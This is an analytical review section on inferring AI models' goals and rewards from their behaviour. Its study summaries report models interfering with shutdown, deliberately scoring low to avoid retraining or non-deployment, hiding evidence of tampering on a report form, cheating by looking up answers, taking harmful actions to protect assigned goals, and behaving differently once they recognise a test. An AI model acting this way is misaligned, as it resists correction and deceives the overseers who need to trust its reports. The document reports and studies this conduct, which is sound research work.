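*CoinRun* (2023) shows how much of the variety in an agent's training can be irrelevant to identifying its reward. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every one, so a reward for the coin and a reward for going right favoured the same moves. This is an example of the ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe. The agent collected the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent managed 55.5%, and the paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

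Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't seeking it, but left at least two other possible goals, going right and reaching the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these by using a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached this wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the agent's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An observer relying on those estimates would have inferred that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and expected it to stop there.

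In another test, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it was mainly following colour rather than shape.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere. But an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using the location as a guide until training had spread the cheese over quite a large region.

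An agent that fails after a change may have lost its abilities rather than revealed a different goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a test for this and try it on a small grid. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if it were seeking some square, and how probable under an arbitrary policy with no goal. For an agent that went to the goal's old location, the first probability was about 8 million times the second. For an agent that got stuck when they moved its starting point, the test gave only a 7% chance that it had a goal. The test can only recognise goals on the observer's list, which here contained single squares.

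### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes.

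On open grids, every move in the test set was optimal, so the model wasn't just heading in one direction like the CoinRun agent. It made more mistakes on larger and denser grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its average performance. This doesn't rule out a slight preference for going right, which would help on some grids and hurt on others, and so could disappear from the average.

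The researchers also added a key to the grid. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wasted moves were towards the key. When the grid had two equally short routes, the model picked up a key lying on one of them 67% of the time.

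A reward only for reaching the goal doesn't explain this. A small additional reward for keys would, and so would a habit of treating keys as useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The key slightly lowered the model's success rate on the two-route grid, from 76% to 71%.

#### Wrong moves and wrong maps

A model may also make a bad move because it has misread the map, and an observer who overlooks this could infer the wrong reward. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The network classified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions.

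On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, some of these moves will be right by luck, because on an open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the reconstructed grids less well (82.5%) than the real ones (about 87%).

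It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the network reads. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity in every layer at once.

### Twelve features of a situation

Computers can calculate an optimal policy for few real tasks. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, instead measured how much each feature of a situation changes a model's behaviour. They built 11 scenarios in which a model can act against people's wishes, which they call unsanctioned behaviour, for example by dismissing a security alert. In each run, they set 12 features randomly and independently, apart from a few that didn't suit a particular scenario. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

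Six of the twelve features are "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent that reasons about how to achieve its goals.

| Feature | What changed | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the model had an assigned goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict | Whether people's aims opposed the model's | Among the largest |
| Threat | Whether the model faced replacement or restriction | Less consistent |
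| Privacy of reasoning | Whether people could supposedly read its reasoning | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether people would review its actions | Inconsistent, seldom large |
| Efficacy | Whether the action would achieve its purpose | Inconsistent, seldom large |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Warning | How clearly the instructions discouraged misconduct | Among the largest |
| Independence | Whether to act alone or consult people | Among the largest |
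| Reasoning advice | How to think about the task | Fairly consistent |
| Irrelevant material | How much there was to read | Differed between developers |
| Date | When the scenario took place | No clear pattern |
| Reasoning tag | The label for the model's written reasoning | Very small |

The statistical model is a logistic regression:

log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

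F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 features, and each c is the effect of a setting. An effect of 0.69 doubles the odds, which would raise a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The starting level b differs for each combination of model and scenario.

#### From an effect to a reward

If the model is an entropy-regularised agent, the coefficients in the regression aren't necessarily changes in reward, because a feature can also change behaviour by changing what the agent expects to happen later or by changing λ. For example, if an agent misbehaves 1% of the time and a confusing message makes it twice as random, it will misbehave 9% of the time, although its reward hasn't changed.

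Adding irrelevant emails made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less. The extra emails don't change what any action achieves, so a reward for outcomes can't easily explain these changes in behaviour, but distraction could.

The regression also leaves large differences between scenarios unexplained, because it gives each scenario its own starting level. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against people's wishes in 89% of runs in one scenario and in none of 1,448 runs in another. A single reward function for all the scenarios would have to account for this gap.

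#### Goals, threats and consequences

When a goal instruction or goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this consistency as a sign of a general tendency rather than a quirk of particular models or scenarios. More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflict, although models varied a lot.

Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models in one scenario, where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase. These models practically never disobeyed without a conflict, but with one they often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, which counted as unsanctioned. The researchers didn't find the models' reasoning obviously misaligned. The models might have been protecting their assigned goal, or they might have thought a serious disagreement was worth checking.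 An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by answering the question and seeing whether the model then sends the email.

Of the features varied, efficacy (whether the action would work) is most like a change in transition dynamics, such as a change in the probability q that a model's choice of task takes effect. If varying efficacy hardly changes the behaviour, most of the model's preference is for the action itself and not for its result. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore regard the small effect of efficacy as some evidence against models being strongly driven by consequences. They add that the models may not have understood whether the action would work, since the scenarios often indicated this subtly but discussed conflicts and threats over several paragraphs.

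The form of the regression could also make efficacy look less important than it is. An agent that cares about consequences should respond to efficacy only when it has something to gain. Suppose efficacy adds 2 to the log odds in runs with a goal conflict and nothing in the others. If half the runs have a conflict and the regression only adds separate effects, the estimated effect of efficacy will be about 1.

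#### What the researchers conclude about motives

Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how much of the explained variation comes from the strategic features. If the strategic features alone improved the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50 and all twelve together by 100, the strategic share would be 55%. The actual share was slightly over half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. The share didn't clearly rise or fall with model capability. The researchers say it is unclear whether half is a large share.

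The researchers are similarly cautious about motives. They had hoped to test theories about goal-seeking AI, but that requires an explicit model of what the agent believes and wants, which they didn't produce. The scenarios were also unusual. The models hardly ever misbehaved in the first versions, so the researchers revised the scenarios until they did. They tested each revision on random combinations of features, to avoid favouring the features they expected to matter. Testing this way makes comparisons between features fairer, but it doesn't show how models behave in ordinary use.

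### Weighing assigned goals against harms

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) come closer to fitting a reward. They study Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, in situations where it can preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They pair each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, which gives 252 conflicts.

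First, they ask the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms is more serious. They use the probabilities of its answers to score each goal for importance and each harm for severity. These scores predict the model's preferred answer for 99% of pairs of goals and 98% of pairs of harms.

They then ask the model to choose between causing the harm and losing the goal, and try to predict the log odds of its choice:

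log odds of choosing harm = α + β₁ × importance of the goal − β₂ × severity of the harm

An agent would follow this formula if it received a reward for keeping the goal and a separate penalty for the harm. The table shows how much of the variation each version explains in conflicts that the researchers did not use to fit it.

| Information used to predict the choice | Variation explained |
|---|---|
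| Importance of the goal | 23% |
| Severity of the harm | 30% |
| Both | 56% |
| Both, with an interaction between them | 59% |
| A separate effect for each goal and harm, fitted to the conflicts | 81% |
| The same, with an interaction | 89% |

The formula with both scores does almost as well when the researchers leave out every conflict involving a particular goal or harm. The model therefore isn't following a rule based only on the harm or only on the goal. Two goals borrowed from well-known safety evaluations were near the middle of the importance scale, so a more important goal would probably have led to harmful choices more often in those evaluations.

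The gap between 56% and 81% is evidence against a single reward for all these questions. Separate effects for each goal and harm explain most of the choices, but those effects don't match the scores from the direct comparisons. The model may rate losing one goal as worse than losing another when it compares them directly, yet be less willing to cause harm to keep the first. The formula is also lenient, since β₁ and β₂ can take any values in the fit, so it doesn't test whether a point of importance counts equally in both kinds of question.

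#### Changing how the choice appears

Jaipersaud and Creager next put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional stories, which made the model much more likely to refuse. Their fitted line implies that for a conflict that was evenly balanced in the short version, the model would make the harmful choice less than once in 1,000 times in the story version. The ranking of the conflicts stayed roughly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

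The model chose harm in 48% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence and in 74% when it had to use a tool. The stories, including the goal and the harm, were the same in both versions, so a reward that depends only on those two can't explain the difference.

In a simulated mailbox, the harmful action became rarer as the model had to work out more for itself:

| What the model had to discover | Runs ending in the harmful action |
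|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| Which action would preserve the goal | 25% |
| That and the relevant facts | 3% |

In 84% of the runs behind the last figure, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. It took the harmful action in about one in six of the remaining runs, so the figure is not good evidence that the model had become much more careful. More generally, a low rate of harm is poor evidence of a preference against harm unless the observer knows that the agent understood the choice.

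#### Acting on an answer the model didn't give

In a further experiment, the researchers inserted an answer to the short question into the transcript, as if the model had given it, and then asked the model to act. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time when the inserted answer was the harmful choice, and about 3% of the time when it was a refusal. These figures varied little between conflicts, including ones where the model would rarely have given the inserted answer itself.

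Jaipersaud and Creager conclude that, in this restricted setting, the model's one-word answer almost perfectly predicts its action. The experiment also counts against a reward based only on outcomes. An agent that disliked the harm would have a second chance to avoid it when it acted. This model nearly always acted in line with the transcript, so consistency with its apparent earlier choice mattered more than the harm or the goal.

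### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown. They might have valued their own survival or been trying to finish the problems.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers varied the instructions and timing in a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work first.

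| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| The instruction also says that compliance comes before the task | 100% |
| The model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown after the task, with the original instructions | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. These results rule out a desire for survival strong enough to override a clear instruction. They are consistent with a model that is trying to complete its task and is unsure which instruction has priority.

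A commenter on the post objects that the models may still have reasoned that avoiding shutdown was useful, but cared more about following instructions. Avoiding shutdown was worth something during the task because it let the model finish, but the result for a shutdown after the task suggests that it was worth little once the task was over. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, staying on contributed to the model's value function but may have had no reward of its own.

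Google DeepMind accepts that the model may still have a mild preference for survival. Its experiment was poorly suited to detecting one, because it raised the stakes only when the instructions were already clear. Suppose survival is worth 1 point to the model and λ is 1. With a clear instruction that produces 99.9% compliance, the threat of replacement would add only about two failures per 1,000 runs. In the version with 84% compliance, the same threat would reduce compliance to about 66%. This fits Villin and colleagues' finding that a simulated agent's behaviour is most informative when the agent is nearly indifferent between its options.

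### Deliberately low scores

*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya, examines a test where a model reads that scoring above 50% in arithmetic will prevent its deployment and lead to training that removes its arithmetic ability. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. When the rule penalised low scores instead, it scored that low in only 1% of runs, so it was clearly failing on purpose in the original test.

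R1 may have scored low in order to be deployed, or because it inferred that the user wanted a low score. Its written reasoning suggested the second explanation. The prompt said that the purpose was to find out whether the model could be deployed, and R1 sometimes interpreted this as a request to qualify. The researchers reworded the material in two ways to make clear that the rule wasn't an instruction, while keeping its consequences. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% with one version and 4.2% with the other.

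If R1 had strongly wanted to be deployed, it would have kept failing. But both rewordings also indicated that the rule wasn't meant for the model. A model that wanted to be deployed but thought it shouldn't use that information would also have stopped.

The same changes reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to zero, but the explanation for o3's behaviour is disputed. Other researchers have found that o3 deliberately scored low to avoid losing its abilities or its deployment, but not to avoid unrelated consequences. It did this even with some prompts that didn't mention deployment, so confusion about that sentence can't be the whole explanation.

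### Several motives at once

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson investigate a case where R1 hid evidence of tampering. R1 read a note saying that someone had made a test too easy in order to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. Later, a form asked whether R1 had noticed anything suspicious. R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4% when the note came from an employee.

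If R1 had cared only about weapons, it shouldn't have mattered who wrote the note. R1 also doubted the two notes about equally often, so greater trust in its earlier copy doesn't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self, much as Qwen acted on answers inserted into its transcript. But consistency wasn't enough by itself. When the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, R1 hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs. It also hid the tampering much less often when the note told it to make its own decision.

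A different model, Kimi K2 Thinking, cheated at a guessing game by looking up the answer. It cheated in 77% of runs when 30% of the hints were wrong, and less often as the hints became more reliable, down to 8% when they were all correct. Most of the cheating therefore depended on how hard the honest method was. *Model Incrimination* (2026) concludes that this model takes shortcuts because it is disposed to avoid effort, but could not establish whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes.

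In Aditya and Gerson's most complicated case, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's email to investors and found that the company's main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email, against the company's interests, in 65% of runs. Changing the surveillance target from people to vehicles reduced the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single change. The model often gave protecting investors or obeying the law as its reason, and mentioned ethics less often.

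Ethical concern alone doesn't explain the disclosures either. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. The researchers infer that it was mainly warning people who could lose money by acting on incomplete information. It apparently wasn't protecting the company, since telling the model that disclosure would cause serious damage barely changed the rate, which was 64%.

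Another motive barely showed when features were changed one at a time. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden, with nothing else changed, lowered the disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%, which wasn't statistically significant. After several other reasons for disclosure were removed, including signs that the email was misleading, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. In log odds, the effect of the country grew from about 0.3 to 2.0. A formula that gives each feature a fixed effect, like the one in Järviniemi and colleagues' study, can't reproduce this growth. To find such a motive, an experimenter has to vary features in combination and include the combinations in the analysis.

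## Tests of whether a model has one objective across contexts

Combining behaviour from several environments requires assuming that the agent has the same reward in all of them. An observer can also use the two-environment theorem to test this assumption. Cao and colleagues write that a consistent reward "either does not exist, or is identified" up to a constant. If it doesn't exist, either the assumption or the observer's model of how the agent chooses is wrong.

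The earlier two-state example can produce such a contradiction. Each action leads to the state with the same number, and the observer sees the agent's policy at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Only three of the four equations are independent, which leaves one condition for a single reward to explain both policies. The change in discount factor must shift the log odds of choosing state 1 by the same amount from both states. If the log odds fall by 0.4 from state 0 and rise by 0.4 from state 1, no single reward explains both policies.

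Two policies can also satisfy this condition when the reward has changed. Suppose an agent has no rewards in the first environment but loses 0.4 points in the second whenever it moves to state 1. It then chooses state 1 half the time in the first environment and about 40% of the time in the second. The earlier agent, which always lost 0.9 points for moving to state 1 and gained 1 point for being there, behaved exactly the same way. The observer would find a perfect fit and infer rewards that this agent never had.

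A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. Such a coincidence is much less likely on the 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 301 conditions, or when the observer adds a third environment.

### Why a separate reward for each context explains nothing

As with system instructions, an observer can always avoid the contradiction by letting the reward depend on the context, because the one-environment formula then gives a separate reward for each context. With ten contexts on the grid, the ten rewards contain 5,000 unknown numbers, while the policies provide only 4,000 independent probabilities. Any ten policies can be fitted this way, so no behaviour could count against the explanation, and it predicts nothing about an eleventh context.

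The experiments on language models restrict the influence of context in different ways, which partly explains why their conclusions seem to conflict.

### One belief behind many decisions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could explain a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked the model three questions about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision.

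Twelve of the decisions came in three forms that should be equivalent for a model that maximises its expected payoff. For example, these three all mean that the model should act if it thinks the probability of disease is at least 20%:

| Form | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Costs | Missing a case is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy patient |
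| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

A model that puts the probability at 25% should screen the patient in the first two forms and accept the bet in the third. If the threshold rises to 33.3%, with the costs and the bet changed to match, the same model should decline all three.

The researchers assume that the model has one degree of belief, z, for each case. For the three forms, they can then use a single formula:

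log odds of acting = α + β(log odds of z − log odds of the threshold)

They require that a stronger belief never makes the model less likely to act. They point out that without restrictions like this, a single number could encode any behaviour. Context-specific rewards have a form of the same problem.

Researchers inferred a hidden number, z, for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable of nine models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order (guessing would get 50%) and explained 60–90% of the variation. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't improve the predictions.

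In a harder test, the researchers left out one of the three forms, one of the three domains, or one of each when fitting the formula, then predicted the answers they had left out. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, explaining about 60–80% of the variation. Predictions for the less capable models were much less accurate than they were on the forms and domains used for fitting. Wording also affected these models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, but it had little effect on the most capable ones.

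This is good evidence that capable models make decisions consistently, which the identification theorems also require. It is much weaker evidence that they have one objective, because the prompts stated the payoffs. A model that computes a probability and then applies whatever rule it is given would pass the test without preferring any outcome. All the prompts also asked for reasoning before the answer, which gives a model the chance to do this.

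Even a model's belief depends partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An observer who combines answers from separate conversations may therefore be combining slightly different beliefs.

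### Coherent rankings of outcomes

To find out what a model prefers when nobody states the payoffs, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and modelled the choices as

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

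where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 point and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time. This is close to the entropy-regularised agent, with normal noise instead of Gumbel noise.

The formula fitted larger models better, partly because their preferences were rarely cyclic. The largest models had a less than 1% probability of preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, or the reverse, whereas random choices would produce such a cycle 25% of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

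Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some outcomes as a means to others. They wrote 20 small decision processes, each with two starting states and two final ones, and looked for a reward on the final states that would explain the utilities of all four. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the transition probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work made a promotion less likely, so not every set of utilities would fit the pattern.

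#### Time discounting

In another experiment, the researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months, and found the amount at which each model was indifferent. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic curve tended to fit larger models better than smaller ones. They left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

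A model that really plans this way could fail the two-environment test even though its reward never changed. But answers about money the model will never receive are weak evidence of how it plans, and it may simply be giving the answers people would give.

#### Robustness to wording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's utilities depend on how the questions are asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long records of software-engineering work. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

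These checks show that the rankings aren't an accident of phrasing, but they all use the same task, in which the model states a preference between two outcomes.

### Changing the format or the task

A well-known finding in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparisons between countries with a scale instead of a forced choice. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries.

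They conclude that the original result is largely a product of the forced choice. This is a good reason not to treat that result as a measure of how much the model values lives, but a single reward could still produce both results. Suppose that λ is 1 and that, compared with favouring the second country, favouring the first is worth 1 more point and declaring them equal is worth 8 more. The model would choose the first country 73% of the time if it had to pick one, but would declare them equal 99.9% of the time if it could. The forced choice would then reveal a real difference in reward that is far too small to matter whenever the model can treat people equally.

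Other results in the paper are harder to reconcile with stable preferences. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. In a simulated hiring task, a model's preferences between the same cover letters changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions when it was asked to explain its rating before giving it.

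#### The same choice in a different piece of writing

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The first set of choices was between countries, on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing the sampling temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance. Changing the task therefore had a much larger effect than the changes tested in earlier robustness checks.

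They then repeated part of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. Two results point in different directions:

- The overall ranking hardly changed. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.96.
- 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks, and the exchange rate between a typical pair of outcomes was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another.

The high correlation is less impressive than it looks because the list includes outcomes as different as a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which almost any sensible set of preferences would rank the same way. The disagreements were concentrated in comparisons between human lives, between animals and between outcomes for the model itself. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the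 seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

The figure of 2.47 probably overstates the instability. It compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, and these would differ through sampling error alone. The average difference between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. Exchange rates are also ratios of utilities, with "no change" set to zero. If an outcome's utility moves from 0.1 to 0.25, all its exchange rates change by a factor of 2.5, although the model is close to indifferent about it in both cases. Rates between human lives and large sums of money should be less affected by this, but they still varied by a factor of 1.89.

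These results rule out a reward that depends only on which outcome the model chooses. They are consistent with a reward for writing what suits the task, since a good Reddit post may express different opinions from a good school essay. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants.

The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more consistent. More capable models may be better at working out what a prompt calls for, which would explain why they answer similarly when three prompts describe the same decision but differently when the prompts describe different pieces of writing.

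A related test measures inconsistency directly, as the distance between a model's answers and the closest answers that any single utility function could give. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to six models' estimates of how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies in all three categories. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result concerns the reliability of their numerical answers more than any objective of their own.

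### From stated preferences to behaviour

If a model's ranking of outcomes reflects a reward it pursues generally, it should also work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of its other choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it what the sponsor would fund if its entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prize.

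| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks highly instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort added | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize instead of no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, and its confidence interval has an upper limit of only 53.6%. The plea for effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges noticed the improvement. The harmful prizes show that the models didn't ignore the text about the prize.

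A single reward for outcomes can still explain the result if the models didn't believe the sponsor would pay, or didn't expect better writing to improve their chances. Either would weaken the link between effort and outcome, as when a model learns that its choice of task probably won't take effect. Zhou and Ackerman didn't vary how much the outcome depended on the quality of the work. Unless such an explanation accounts for the result, it is strong evidence against using utilities from one kind of question to predict behaviour in another.

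Utilities may transfer better when the observer infers them from decisions with consequences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated utilities from models' choices between actions with uncertain results, and found that these utilities described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

#### Before and after reasoning

Behaviour can also vary while the situation and the goal stay the same. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B on a single 9-by-9 grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They compared its move after reasoning with its move when it had to answer immediately.

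Like Arghal and colleagues, they read the model's beliefs about the grid from its internal activity. They also used a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the model valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value it gave up by not making the best move according to that belief and those values:

gap = value of the best move − value of the move it made

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The decoded beliefs also became less precise, so the improvement didn't come from more precise beliefs about the grid. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction.

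The fitted values predicted behaviour poorly. They predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The gap may have fallen partly because the values fit better after reasoning, since the researchers estimated them separately for each condition and from the model's own moves.

Even so, the study shows how a test of the shared-reward assumption could go wrong. If a model reasons at length in one context and answers immediately in another, its behaviour may differ because it plans better in the first. An observer who assumes that it plans equally well in both would conclude that its reward had changed. Keeping the amount of reasoning constant across contexts would rule out this explanation.

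#### Values in real conversations

Ordinary conversations cover far more contexts than any of these experiments. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchy of the values that appear in real-world interactions with a language model. Such data can show which values a model expresses in response to which requests, but can't by itself test whether a single reward explains them.

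Suppose a model stresses accuracy when people ask about history and kindness when they ask about a bereavement. It may have a different reward for each topic, or it may have one reward that includes both accuracy and kindness, with kindness having little bearing on history questions. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need requests where both values matter, such as a grieving person asking a factual question with a painful answer.

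### Tests that the model can recognise

Any experiment that varies prompts, contexts or environments can also mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The experimenter may then be measuring a policy that the model doesn't follow in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use by showing them 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asking which were which. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but newer models have since replaced it, so current models may well be better at this.

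The comparison is imperfect because the models' judgements depended partly on who had written the sessions, and all of them rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. Another limitation is that their measure tests what a model can work out when asked, and a model may never make that judgement in the middle of a task.

A model's internal activity can also differ between test prompts and real ones even when its output doesn't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and the classifiers separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs stated too often that it was in a test.

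There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which inserting or removing a model's written reasoning about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly. In other experiments, researchers altered the internal activity associated with awareness. The size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

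#### What recognition does to the inference

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of the runs it classifies as tests and in 60% of the others. If it correctly classifies 80% of tests, the experimenter will observe the shortcut in 20% of test runs. If it misclassifies 10% of real sessions as tests, it will take the shortcut in 55% of real sessions.

Adding more test environments doesn't correct this error. If the model recognises each one equally well as a test, one reward may fit its behaviour in all of them, and the shared-reward assumption will appear to hold. The experiment leaves out real use, the only context that could contradict the assumption.

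Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no real consequences. In both cases, it may have the same reward in tests and in real use but expect its actions to have different consequences. The shared-reward assumption is then true, but the observer assumes the wrong transition dynamics, because the model doesn't believe that the files, services and people in the test are real.

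#### More realistic tests

An experimenter can try to make the tests harder for the model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated use of GPT-5.2 with real traffic on three measures of evaluation awareness. Rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, much closer than rates in traditional handwritten tests.

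Developers can make a similar comparison for a new model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often Beam says that it is being tested. On the developer's safety tests, apart from one about jailbreaks, the rate was consistent with the normal rate on real prompts. The report adds that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

Realistic simulations, like ordinary use, contain few informative situations, such as a faulty test in a coding task. Adding these unusual situations can make a simulation look staged. An experimenter could reduce this problem by making one small change to a recorded real session, such as altering one expected value in its tests, and then checking whether the change makes the session easier to recognise as an evaluation.

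### Weaker assumptions and what they cost

If no single reward fits all contexts, an observer can make a weaker assumption. The two main options are to treat the context as part of the state, or to assume that the rewards in different contexts share a few components.

#### The context as part of the state

Treating the context as part of the state allows a separate reward for each context. Two environments still determine the reward within a context, so the observer needs two for each context. For a language model, these could be two versions of the tools under each set of system instructions.

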